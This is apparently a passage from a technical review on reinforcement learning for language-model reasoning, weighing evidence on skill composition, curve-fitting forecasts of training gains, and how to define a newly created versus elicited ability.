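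Even problems that require combining skills may not help if they are too hard at the start. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes an experiment with chains of calculations in which each result feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well when the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without those examples, it did not improve the model, although the model could do each part separately. *Select and Improve* presents this as a conflict with Yuan and colleagues' result, but the two results may be compatible. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model could already solve given enough attempts, so training had correct answers to reward, while a model that starts with three to five parts may produce none.

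The structure of a combination matters as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, drew each Countdown solution as a tree, with a branch for each smaller calculation. For example, (a + b) × (c − d) has two equal branches, while a − (b ÷ (c + d)) has most of its calculations in the right branch. The model learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, unbalanced ones, and it remained unreliable on right-heavy trees. It also solved problems with more numbers than those in training and with tree shapes it had not seen, so it was reusing parts of solutions.

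All of these tasks are artificial, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that real problems rarely divide so neatly into separate skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) comes closer to ordinary training by joining existing problems so that the model needs the answer to one to solve the next. The table compares ordinary training with training on two-part problems. The test uses three-part problems, and each score is an average over eight attempts.

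| Model size | Ordinary training | Training on two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

This shows that practice on short combinations can help with longer ones on tasks that don't use invented functions. But the models with ordinary training solved 40 to 70% of the three-part problems in a single attempt, so they could already solve most of these problems, and the gain could be mainly in reliability. The artificial experiments are still the stronger evidence that training on combinations makes new problems solvable.

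### Sudden success after long failure

Sun and colleagues looked for problems that a model could not solve at all. They adapted *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Players can use only two kinds of component, one that reads and removes the colour at the front of the tape and one that adds a colour to the end. The researchers invented a small programming language for describing these factories and wrote new puzzles for it, so the model could not have seen the solutions in pretraining.

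In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept any tape that contains a particular sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only complete solutions, failed too.

Sun and colleagues therefore began with partial credit. They ran each program on a set of test tapes and rewarded the model for the share the program sorted correctly, so training could favour the better of two wrong programs. This reward stopped helping after about 100 steps, when complete solutions were still extremely rare. They switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, the success rate stayed below 1%. It then rose suddenly, and the model eventually solved every test puzzle.

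The model may have been learning during the long flat stretch. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 answers each, so 450 steps produced about 346,000 answers. Even if only one in a thousand was correct, that would be about 350 correct answers. As correct answers become more common, more of the 16-answer groups contain one, and learning speeds up. A sudden rise by itself is therefore weak evidence of a new ability, since Li and Liu's formula for reweighting existing answers can also produce a sudden rise.

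The better evidence is how rarely the starting model succeeded. Wang and colleagues use the rule that after n failures and no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n. After 128 failures on a single puzzle, the rate could be as high as 2.3%. But the 12,800 failures across all 100 test puzzles limit the average rate to about 0.023%, or one in 4,300. If the starting model could solve these puzzles at all, training raised its success rate several thousandfold.

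The partial credit helped the model, because the test tapes showed which wrong programs were closest to working, but nobody showed the model a correct program. The result is also narrow. The training and test puzzles came from the same family and differed mainly in the sequence the factory had to find, and one general method can solve them all.

Partial credit did not work everywhere. On a harder family called PREPEND, the partial-credit score rose slightly and then levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution.

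Sun and colleagues also tried replacing partial credit with easier puzzles. They trained the model on three basic families, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and then on HAS. Training on the intermediate family that involved matching colour patterns led to near-complete success on HAS. The other family treated colours as the digits of a number, and the model trained on it made little further progress on HAS. The easier problems therefore had to teach a relevant method, in this case pattern matching.

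In the same study, training on separate skills worked better. Sun and colleagues trained the model to write programs that predict the path of an object bouncing inside a container. The training lasted 300 steps and covered six basic types of scene, including moving containers and scenes with gravity. On new combinations of these types, the model's success rate rose from near zero to between 60 and 70%. Combining maths skills in *OMEGA* had not worked. Sun and colleagues suggest that the programming task was different because a programmer can often put the code for two effects side by side without inventing a new method.

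The model did fairly well on slightly harder versions of the scenes, but solved fewer than 10% of the hard ones. Its success rate also stayed near zero on scenes arranged so that the object repeats a perfectly regular path. These scenes require a different kind of solution, which the model didn't find by practicing on ordinary ones.

### Worked solutions for unsolved problems

Cai and colleagues gave the model more direct help. They sampled each training problem up to 256 times to see which ones the model solved easily, rarely or never. They chose 10 problems that it solved only after many attempts and 10 that it failed to solve, and had a stronger model write solutions to all 20. After briefly fine-tuning the model on these solutions, they trained it with ordinary GRPO on a wider set of problems, keeping enough solvable ones to provide a signal. They repeated the process three times, measuring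 the model again before each round.

They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary training had lowered it slightly. Before training, the five models had failed in all 256 attempts on a combined total of 538 problems. After training, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that they had solved before, so the number of unsolved problems fell only to 350.

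The stronger model may have supplied the new abilities, as in distillation. Twenty problems per round is very little compared with distillation, but a few examples may be enough to show a model a new way of working. Cai and colleagues compared their method with the starting model and with ordinary reinforcement learning. To measure what reinforcement learning added, they would also need to compare it with a model trained only on the worked solutions.

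Some of the starting scores also look too low. One of the five models was an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from a later version of R1. In these tests it solved only 16.7% of the AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts, whereas R1-Zero scored 77.9% in a single attempt. R1-Zero is much larger, but the gap is still surprising. A tight limit on answer length could explain it, in which case part of the improvement might come from learning to finish within the limit.

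Outside help during training matters less if the question is only whether the trained model can do something new, because the models had to solve every test problem alone. The same applies to reverse curriculum learning, provided that the developer tests the model on complete problems. Outside help does matter if the claim is that reinforcement learning found the new solutions by itself, and the *Manufactoria* result is better evidence for that claim.

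### Search agents and the questions left out of training

Most of this evidence comes from puzzles, maths and short programs, but *KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, tests agents that search large collections of documents. Databricks trained one version of an open model, GLM 4.5 Air, to find a person, place or other item that meets several conditions at once. The relevant facts are spread across about 100,000 documents, and the agent can take up to 200 steps to find them.

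The model wrote its own training questions by exploring the documents, then tried to answer each one several times. Databricks discarded the questions that the model always or never answered correctly and used the rest for a round of reinforcement learning. It then tested the trained model on the discarded questions as well. Of those that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts, the trained model answered 37.2% correctly at least once. Of those that the starting model had always answered correctly, the trained model got 6.4% wrong in some attempts but none wrong in every attempt.

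Because the unsolved questions had played no part in training, the improvement must have carried over from other questions. But 16 attempts are too few to show that the starting model could not answer the unsolved ones. If it had a 2% chance of answering a question correctly, it would fail 16 times in a row 72% of the time. A second set of 16 attempts would then produce at least one correct answer 28% of the time, without any training. Giving the starting model 16 more attempts at each unsolved question would show how much of the 37.2% is due to chance. On the other hand, Databricks notes that some of the unsolved questions may have had wrong reference answers, in which case training could not have helped with them.

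Databricks trained another version to write reports on biomedical research, scoring each report by how much of the required information it contained. After three rounds of training, the better of two reports scored higher on average than the best of 16 from the starting model. Databricks takes this as evidence that training did more than sharpen the model. However, training could produce the same result by making rare successes much more common. Yue and colleagues typically saw base models catch up only after tens or hundreds of attempts, so 16 attempts may be too few for the starting model to do so.

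A further experiment helps to explain what the document-search agent learned. During a long search, its record of earlier steps becomes too large, and it has to write a shorter summary before continuing. Databricks tested the starting model and the trained agent in both roles, as searcher and as summary writer:

| Model doing the search | Summaries by the starting model | Summaries by the trained agent |
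|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44% | 54% |
| Trained agent | 46% | 57% |

Changing only the searcher raised accuracy by 2 points, while changing only the summary writer raised it by 10. Most of the improvement therefore came from keeping the right information during a long search. This skill helps with almost any similar question, which could explain why the agent improved on questions it had never trained on.

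## Whether the fitted curves hold beyond their data

The first two views are mostly consistent for completed training runs but differ on larger ones. Khatri and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. Ord's compute estimates extend a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so performance keeps improving, but each further gain requires much more compute.

In the earlier worked example, the line reaches almost 0.70 at a million GPU-hours, while the S-curve reaches 0.597. A developer who had used 100,000 GPU-hours and wanted to reach 0.65 would need a little over four times that amount if the line continued, but could never get there if the S-curve were right, because its ceiling is 0.60.

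The line and the curve are hard to distinguish using measurements up to 100,000 hours. Between 1,000 and 100,000 hours, they never differ by more than 1.7 percentage points, and at 200,000 hours the gap is only 2.4 points. On a competition with 30 problems, such as AIME, one problem is worth 3.3 points. The gap approaches ten points only at a million hours, ten times the length of the longest run by Khatri and colleagues.

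In principle, the start of a run could help, because the gap between the curve and the line is much larger there. At 100 hours the curve gives 0.303 and the line gives 0.204. But researchers usually leave this stretch out of their fits. Even a clean bend at the bottom would reveal the ceiling only if the top of the curve mirrored the bottom. The S-shaped formula assumes this symmetry, but a real run may not have it.

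### Two curves fitted to the same runs

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, published in October 2026, tests both shapes on the same data. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model twice with GRPO, once on 48,000 maths problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. They tested the models on programming and planning as well as maths, so some forecasts were for tasks unlike the training problems.

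The table shows some of the fits. The last two columns give the share of the variation in scores that each shape explains.

| Training problems | Test | Ceiling of S-curve | Slope of line (points per tenfold compute) | Explained by S-curve | Explained by line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | MATH500 | 100% | 6.4 | 98.2% | 97.5% |
| Maths | AIME 2024 | 36.1% | 13.0 | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| Maths | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 100% | 2.9 | 88.1% | 84.5% |
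| Maths and code | MATH500 | 90.4% | 7.0 | 96.5% | 94.8% |
| Maths and code | AIME 2024 | 46.6% | 21.9 | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Maths and code | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 48.5% | 4.5 | 87.3% | 85.7% |

The two shapes do about equally well within the fitted range. The S-curve is slightly better in most rows, but this is weak evidence in its favor because it has three adjustable constants and the line has two.

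The Berkeley team gives the AIME 2024 slopes for the two runs as 5.66 and 9.52 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or about 13 and 22 points per tenfold increase. One slope is two thirds steeper than the other, although both runs started from the same model and used the same maths problems. Ord's figure of 16.5 points per tenfold increase, from OpenAI's chart for o1, lies between the two. The team says the slopes summarise the fitted range and warns against reading them as lasting rates of improvement.

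The ceilings are even less certain. On MATH500, the fit for the maths-only run gave a ceiling of 100%, the highest value the team allowed. The data levelled off too little to determine a ceiling, so the 100% is not a forecast of a perfect score. On LiveCodeBench, the fitted ceiling for the other run was 48.5% when the team measured compute in GPU-hours but 38.0% when they counted training steps.

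During the extra training, the maths-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with added coding problems levelled off. For the second run, the S-curve gave better forecasts for MATH500, AIME, a planning test and the average of all the tests. That run had scored 46.2% on AIME 2024 by step 200, so the S-curve allowed a further gain of less than half a point, while the line implied about six more points by step 350. Forecasts for individual programming and planning tests were less reliable than those for maths with either curve shape.

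A run that levels off is evidence against the line, but one that stays on the line doesn't rule out an S-curve, because it may still be in the middle of one with a higher ceiling than the fit suggested. The maths-only run is therefore a reason to distrust ceilings estimated from its first 200 steps, but it doesn't show that the run had no ceiling.

### Why both shapes fit

The Berkeley team also proved that both shapes closely approximate a simplified form of reasoning training over a short range. In their theory, a model first chooses a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. Let u be the probability that it chooses a strategy that works for the training problem. If the penalty for moving away from the base model is very small, then u grows at a rate proportional to

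u²·(1 − u)²

The rate is nearly eight times higher when u is 50% than when it is 10% or 90%. Progress is slow at first because the model rarely tries a strategy that works, and slow at the end because few failures remain to learn from. The middle of the curve looks nearly straight on a logarithmic axis.

The proof requires strong conditions:

- The model trains on only one problem.
- Its skill in carrying out a strategy has stopped changing, so that only the choice of strategy still improves.
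- At the start of the fitted stretch, all the strategies that work are equally likely, and so are all those that don't.
- Training on the one problem helps with every problem in the test.

Real training uses thousands of problems, and progress on some can undo progress on others. The guarantee also weakens as the range widens, because the possible error grows roughly with the square of the change in u. In one of the team's examples, u rises from 65% to 95%, and the error could be as large as 4.9 percentage points for the S-curve and 1.75 for the line. The theorem helps explain why two such different formulas can describe the same data, but it doesn't justify trusting either far beyond that data. The team says longer forecasts need their own tests.

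### Games with a known ceiling

Researchers faced similar questions when training programs to play games. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In Hex, two players compete to connect opposite sides of the board.

Jones measured strength in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. He set perfect play at zero, using an existing program that plays perfectly on boards of this size. Each training run followed a rough S-curve. The best achievable rating rose by about 500 points with each tenfold increase in compute, so a player with twice its opponent's compute would win about two thirds of the time. The rise stopped at zero, the rating of perfect play.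 Jones therefore knew the ceiling before fitting his curves, whereas Khatri and colleagues had to infer theirs from the bend in the curve.

He also showed that results on small boards can be used to predict results on larger ones. Each one-step increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, and forecasts for the large boards became more accurate as he added small boards to the fit. A similar rule for reasoning would let a developer forecast results on hard problems from results on easy ones. But a harder maths problem may need an idea that easier ones never use, whereas a larger Hex board is the same game with more cells.

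*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar scaling in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. Since Elo ratings depend on who plays whom, the choice of opponents might have produced some of this regularity. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) checked this by rating AlphaZero players only on their results against solvers, programs that calculate good moves directly. The relation between strength and model size was almost the same.

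### Scores that rise unevenly

Many tasks have no opponent and therefore no natural rating. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with StarPilot, a video game in which the player earns 1 point for each enemy destroyed and 10 for reaching the end of a level. A player needs some skill in aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. The average score can therefore jump without a matching jump in skill, so there is no reason to expect its curve to be smooth.

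Hilton and colleagues replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the least compute needed to train a model of any size to the same score. All players who average 10 points therefore have the same intrinsic performance, however much compute their own training used. With this measure, they found regular laws for how large a model should be for a given amount of compute. But it can't be used to forecast scores that no model has reached, because nobody knows how much compute those scores would take.

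Two of their games did have a measure that improved smoothly. In CoinRun, the player either collects a coin or fails, much as a reasoning model either gets an answer right or doesn't. If p is the success rate, the ratio of failures to successes is (1 − p)/p. Along the best use of compute, this ratio fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.40 in the easy version and 0.48 in the hard one. Such a law has the form

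(1 − p)/p = (Cmid/C)^B

and solving it for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

The CoinRun curve is the S-shaped formula for reasoning training with a starting score of 0 and a ceiling of 100%. CoinRun, a different kind of pass-or-fail task, therefore gives the formula some support, but it provides no evidence for a ceiling below 100%.

The other game was a one-against-one version of Dota 2, where Hilton and colleagues used a rating similar to Elo. The rating followed a power law at first but departed from it at higher levels. They suspected that their models had a maximum attainable rating and tried two formulas that included a maximum. They had too little data at high ratings to choose between the formulas, a difficulty the reasoning studies share.

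They also found that the constants in a scaling law can change during training. In a simple task, labelling handwritten digits, they fitted the law separately to an early, a middle and a late period. The exponent for the amount of experience was considerably lower in the first two periods, especially when the model had to consider only rewards that came soon after its actions. A close fit to the early part of a run can therefore give the wrong constants for the rest.

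### Forecasts at 100 times the compute

The longest tested forecasts come from an October 2026 Google DeepMind study, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. The team trained agents on StarPilot and Craftax, a survival game in which the player explores a series of levels. To calculate Elo ratings, they had each pair of agents separately play the same 1,024 versions of the game and counted the agent with the higher score in each version as the winner.

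They fitted a straight line between the Elo rating and the logarithm of compute, using budgets from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP. They then compared its forecasts with results at 10 and 100 times the largest of those budgets:

| Game | Compute beyond the fit | Forecast Elo | Actual Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10 times | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| StarPilot | 100 times | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 10 times | 2,043 | 2,088 |
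| Craftax | 100 times | 2,267 | 2,186 |

A similar line for the average score did much worse. In StarPilot it fitted the early data well but gave poor forecasts, and in Craftax it didn't even fit the early data. Whether a result looks predictable can therefore depend on the choice of measure.

The Elo forecasts were useful but far from exact. At 100 times the compute, both were about 80 points too high, which is a sixth to a fifth of the gain the line predicted over that range. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase in compute raised the rating by 98 points, while the line predicted 224. This shortfall may be partly because the team tried several model sizes at the smaller budget but only one at the largest. The curve may also have started to bend, and two points beyond the fitted range are too few to distinguish these explanations.

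The Craftax results also departed from a simple trend at low compute. Of two model sizes, the larger did better at 10^14 FLOP, the smaller at 3 × 10^14 and the larger again at 10^15, though the best score still rose with each increase in compute. The DeepMind team suggests that agents first learned to fight enemies, then discovered the greater rewards of entering a dungeon and largely stopped fighting. An agent that replaces one skill with another doesn't need a bigger network, and a smaller network can train on more experience for the same compute.

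The team connects this reversal to "ray interference", in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another. They argue that scaling laws need not exist for arbitrary environments, because the course of learning depends on the arrangement of rewards in each environment. A smooth overall trend can also hide local reversals. Because of this reversal, they left the 10^14 budget out of their Craftax fits for batch size and learning rate.

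An Elo forecast is also less informative than an accuracy forecast, because it predicts how often one agent will beat another but not how many levels either will complete. A developer who wants to know whether a model will solve a certain share of maths problems still has to forecast that share.

### What can bend a curve

A reasoning model's curve may flatten because the model has reached the limit of what it can learn with that method. The cause can also be the training problems, the test, the checker or the training process, and a developer can look for signs of each.

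A model may learn less from a training problem each time it repeats it. If repetition causes the bend in the curve, the score will keep rising on the training problems while it stalls or falls on new ones, and training on fresh problems of the same kind should make it rise again. The bend may appear on one test and not on another. In small-batch runs by Khatri and colleagues, the model stopped improving on outside benchmarks while it was still improving on held-out problems from the training collection.

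A benchmark can also become too easy. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, a study of chess models, found that the fitted slopes of its stronger models became flatter on easy puzzles. To detect this, researchers can give the same versions of the model harder problems and see whether their scores are still rising. The Berkeley models had reached 87% and 88% on MATH500 by step 200 but 25% and 31% on AIME 2025, so AIME 2025 had far more room to show further progress.

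The checker creates a false ceiling if it rejects correct answers. Suppose that 5% of the problems in a test have a wrong reference answer. A model that solved every problem would score 95%, and the curve would level off near that figure. A developer could test for this by having people grade a sample of rejected answers from several points in the run. If the checker is causing the ceiling, correct answers will make up a growing share of the rejected ones as the score levels off. Khatri and colleagues name the programs that checked their maths answers but give no error rate for them. An error rate of a few percent could explain only a small part of a ceiling at 0.645, but it would matter a great deal for a model that scores above 90%.

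A checker that accepts wrong answers has the opposite effect, because the model can learn to produce whatever passes. The measured score then keeps rising after real progress has stopped. If a second, independent checker graded the same answers, its scores would diverge from the first checker's.

Unstable training usually gives warning, such as the rising share of unfinished answers that Khatri and colleagues observed. But some of their runs with the GSPO loss collapsed suddenly partway through. Restarting from an earlier saved version rescued the 8-billion-parameter model, but Llama 4 Scout broke down again after repeated restarts. Larger batches may offer some protection. One large-batch run stayed stable when the share of unfinished answers came close to 7%, which they credit to the many finished answers left in each batch. If several runs with the same settings level off at the same score,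 and few of their answers are unfinished, instability is unlikely to be the cause of the plateau.

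## What counts as a new ability

People disagree about whether reasoning training builds new abilities or makes old ones more reliable, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they mean different things by "new". They often agree about what happened in an experiment. For example, Wang and colleagues accept that training makes a model more accurate at steps it could already do. Yue and colleagues would expect much the same, but Wang and colleagues call the result a new capability.

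### Why strict possibility doesn't work

Under the simplest definition, an ability is new if the base model could never have shown it, however many times it tried. No training could create a new ability by this definition, because a language model normally gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every answer within the length limit is possible too. Wu and colleagues note that training can make an answer common when it almost never appeared before, without changing which answers are possible. Some sampling settings rule out the least likely tokens, but then a developer could "create" an ability just by changing a setting.

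In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores the question and picks every token at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would write any given 100-token proof with a probability of one in 10^500. In the strict sense, it can prove every theorem that has a proof of that length, but they conclude that it has almost no abilities.

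Researchers who adopt the strict definition cannot fully apply it, because they cannot give a model unlimited attempts. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a small set of documents. They define an expansion of ability as solving a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts, but they gave each model only 64. On 100 questions that needed two linked searches, the trained model solved five that the base model had failed and failed one that the base model had solved. Chance could produce a difference that small, and a model that fails a question 64 times may still have a success rate of almost 5% on it.

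Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expands the boundary of ability by reweighting strategies the base model already had. This conclusion contradicts their own definition, because reweighting cannot raise a probability of zero. It makes sense only if the boundary means the set of problems a model can solve in 64 attempts.

### Reach within a budget

Li and Liu therefore ask what a model can produce within a stated budget, which is its reach. They distinguish four cases:

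- The behaviour is already common. The base model usually follows instructions or keeps to a layout, for example, and training makes it do so more consistently.
- The behaviour is rare but appears in a large enough sample. Training can make it usual and greatly raise a benchmark score.
- The behaviour lies behind a barrier of unlikely steps. A long task with tools may require the model to get through several such steps in a row, which almost never happens in ordinary sampling. Something has to preserve partial progress, such as a search program or a reward for intermediate steps.
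- The behaviour is out of reach without new information. The model produces no correct attempts to reward, and it has no examples to imitate.

Li and Liu count the first two as elicitation, and getting a model past a barrier or giving it information it lacked as capability creation. Reinforcement learning and imitation of written solutions can each do either, so the training method doesn't determine which has occurred. The *Manufactoria* puzzles that Sun and colleagues used fit the barrier case fairly well, since partial credit led the model through wrong programs that came closer and closer to working.

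Whether an ability counts as new depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts on average, and training raises this to one in ten. The base model would probably fail in 100 attempts, so the ability would look new, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in a million.

| Attempts allowed | Chance that the base model solves it | Chance that the trained model solves it |
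|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 10% |
| 256 | 0.26% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| 100,000 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | almost 100% |

If the base model can solve a problem within a million attempts but not within 256, training counts as creating an ability under the smaller budget and eliciting one under the larger. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $10, the smaller budget costs about $26 and the larger one $100,000. A company might pay the larger sum for a valuable discovery but not for a routine question. If tokens became cheaper, the base model could solve more problems for the same money without any change to the model.

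A budget may need to limit more than attempts and tokens. Zhai and colleagues also limit the number of rounds in which a model can use its search tool. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, a model must first find the director's name and then search for that person. A model allowed one search per attempt can't do both searches, no matter how often it tries, so it fails unless it already knows or guesses part of the answer.

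### Many steps, each done more reliably

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model gets each step right 70% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all ten right with probability 0.7^10, or 2.8%. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, its success rate on the whole problem rises to 0.95^10, or 60%.

The model would almost certainly have solved this problem within a budget of 256 attempts before training, so the gain is elicitation. On a problem with 40 such steps, the same improvement in each step raises the success rate from about one in 1.6 million to 13%. This takes the problem from far outside the budget to well within it, so the gain is capability creation.

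Supporters of the reliability view would say that the model only learned to make fewer mistakes, and supporters of the new-ability view would reply that it can now finish a task it could not finish before. If both accept the numbers, they disagree only about what to call a new ability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes the related point that the length of task a model can complete is a mathematical transformation of its error rate per step, so the same progress can look small when measured by error rate and unlimited when measured by task length.

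Wang and colleagues argue that training can create new abilities. They describe it as amplifying a model's single steps and thereby creating its ability to solve the whole problem. Their algebra experiment trained models only on single operations, then tested them on longer problems. They classed a longer problem as unsolvable for a model if the model failed all 128 attempts, and as solvable if it succeeded on at least 12.5%. Training moved 22.6% of the unsolvable problems into the solvable group, where the average success rate was about 60%.

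This is a large change, but the untrained model may not have been entirely unable to begin with. In their own five-step example, the untrained model has a success rate of 0.24% and would count as unable. Given 1,024 attempts, the largest number Yue and colleagues used, it would still succeed at least once about 92% of the time.

Some failures may also have come from answer formatting. Wang and colleagues accepted only an exact final answer in a box, and they trained for 100 steps. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short training mainly taught a model to format its answers correctly. After another 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30% to 41% even under lenient marking, so some of the later gain was in reasoning.

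Multiplying the accuracies of single steps can overestimate or underestimate a model's accuracy over many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best one, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy on later steps dropped further when the researchers inserted mistakes into the record of earlier ones, though not in models that reasoned before answering. The researchers attribute such failures to errors in carrying out a plan, not to an inability to reason.

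Models can also succeed on chains of tasks more often than multiplication predicts. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested 19 models on office-style software tasks that required exchanging data with online services. The models succeeded on 74% of chains of 20 tasks, whereas multiplying their success rates on the separate tasks predicted about 41%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a model may recover from an error, and that success on one step may be linked to success on another.

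Researchers can therefore check whether any gain on long problems is larger than the gain on individual steps predicts. If it is, training may also have taught the model to link steps or correct its mistakes. Yuan and colleagues' model seems to have been unable to link steps until it trained on pairs of functions.

### A shorter route to the same answer

A model may learn a shorter method for a task it could already do. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) studied this with an artificial language in which a single letter can replace certain groups of letters. The model had to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens. It had learned to make one replacement at a time, but on the harder problems this took more tokens than the limit allowed.

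On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved none of the 32 problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. During reinforcement learning, it began to combine steps. For example, given rules that turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", it learned to turn "bae" directly into "a". With these shortcuts, it could solve hard problems in 16 attempts.

With a budget of 256 tokens, this counts as capability creation. With a larger budget, the starting model might solve the same problems by the ordinary route, and the gain would then be in efficiency. But a larger budget might not have been enough, because even on the easiest level, where the ordinary route did fit, the starting model solved only 10 of 16 problems in 1,024 attempts.

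Supporters of the reliability view would point out that the model already knew every replacement and had only learned to write less. Abdulsalam and colleagues reply, "The base model provides the ingredients; RL builds the procedures." People can disagree about what the word "new" means for a compressed procedure, but whether the starting model ever used it is a factual question.

Abdulsalam and colleagues could check this in a second experiment, in which Qwen3-4B simplified logical circuits. Before training, the model never applied a shortcut it had not been shown. After training, it correctly applied one such shortcut on seven of nine test circuits, although training had never required it. It is hard to describe this change as an existing habit becoming more frequent, at least within the number of attempts they allowed.

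### A method copied from a stronger model

The two sides come closest to agreeing about distillation. If a student model imitates a stronger model's solutions and then solves problems that were previously outside its reach, both sides would say the student has a new ability. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes work in which researchers interpret the rise in pass@k after distillation as a sign of new knowledge.

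Supporters of the reliability view would credit the teacher, but supporters of the new-ability view could reply that the teacher may have found its method through reasoning training. Testing the student can't settle this, because it is a factual dispute about the teacher's history.

Imitation doesn't always extend reach, either. Li and Liu stress that the mathematics of imitation is the same whether the solutions come from people, a stronger model or the student's own best attempts. If the student could already produce a method in a few dozen attempts, imitation only makes that method more common. Imitation can even reduce reach. When Zhai and colleagues trained the same base model to imitate 200 expert searches, it gained three of the 100 linked-search questions and lost seven. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitating model failed, while the imitating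 model solved one that the other failed. This difference is harder to attribute to chance than the reinforcement-learning model's five gains and one loss against the base model.

### A rare success made dependable

Wu and colleagues found that training enabled a model to reliably solve, in a single attempt, graph-colouring problems that its base model could already solve with enough attempts. This is plainly elicitation by the criterion of reach, though a user may still feel that only the trained model can colour graphs.

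How much the difference matters depends on whether someone can check the answers. A program can easily check a colouring, so a user could run the base model repeatedly and keep the first valid result. A legal opinion or a medical diagnosis may have no such check, and then a correct answer among many wrong ones is of little use. Succeeding once can also be a poor guide to reliability. In the tests by Wan and colleagues, the 19 models differed by only seven percentage points in how often they completed a task at least once in five attempts, but by 44 points in how often they completed it all five times.

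Harding and Sharadin define a model as having an ability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries", meaning that its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. The conditions include the prompt and the sampling method, while the model itself consists of its architecture and parameters. The required level of reliability varies. For a harmful ability, such as producing hate speech, a single success may be enough to cause concern.

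This turns part of the dispute into a factual question. If a better prompt or sampling method makes the base model reliable, the base model already had the ability, and ordinary testing failed to reveal it. Karan and Du's power sampling is evidence of this kind, because it raised single-attempt scores without changing any parameters. If no such method exists, training has given the model an ability in Harding and Sharadin's sense, even though the base model could already produce the correct answers some of the time. The same result can therefore count as a new ability under one definition and not under the other.

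### Objections to reach

Li and Liu concede that there is no single correct way to measure reach. The result depends on the base model, the sampling method, how answers are judged and the available compute. Two researchers can therefore test the same model and disagree about whether its ability is new. Stating the budget lets others see whether two claims really conflict, though the result still depends on these factors.

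Their list of budgets is also a problem because it includes limits on optimisation and on how far a model may move from its base, as well as on sampling and search. If the budget allowed further training, anything training could achieve would already count as within the base model's reach, and capability creation would be impossible by definition. The criterion works only if the budget is limited to what the base model may use to answer, such as attempts, tokens and tools.

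The four cases are not sharply separate. A solution behind a barrier of unlikely steps still has a small overall probability, so enough attempts would find it, as they would a rare solution. Li and Liu describe their fourth case as behaviour to which the base model gives no probability at all, but they also say that this almost never happens in a language model. In practice, the case has to include behaviour too improbable for any realistic search to find.

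Any cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary, because success rates change gradually. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by leaving a gap between their two thresholds. They count a rise as a new ability only if it goes from below 2.3% to above 12.5%, so a rise from 2% to 3% doesn't qualify.

Whether a behaviour counts as new also depends on how narrowly it is described. Almost every long answer is new if the behaviour is one exact proof, but almost nothing is new if it is "doing mathematics". The shortcuts that Abdulsalam and colleagues found are new as procedures, even if the answers they lead to are not. A correct final answer may also come from a lucky guess. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model guessing at random has about a 64% chance of producing it at least once in 1,024 attempts, even if it cannot solve the problem.

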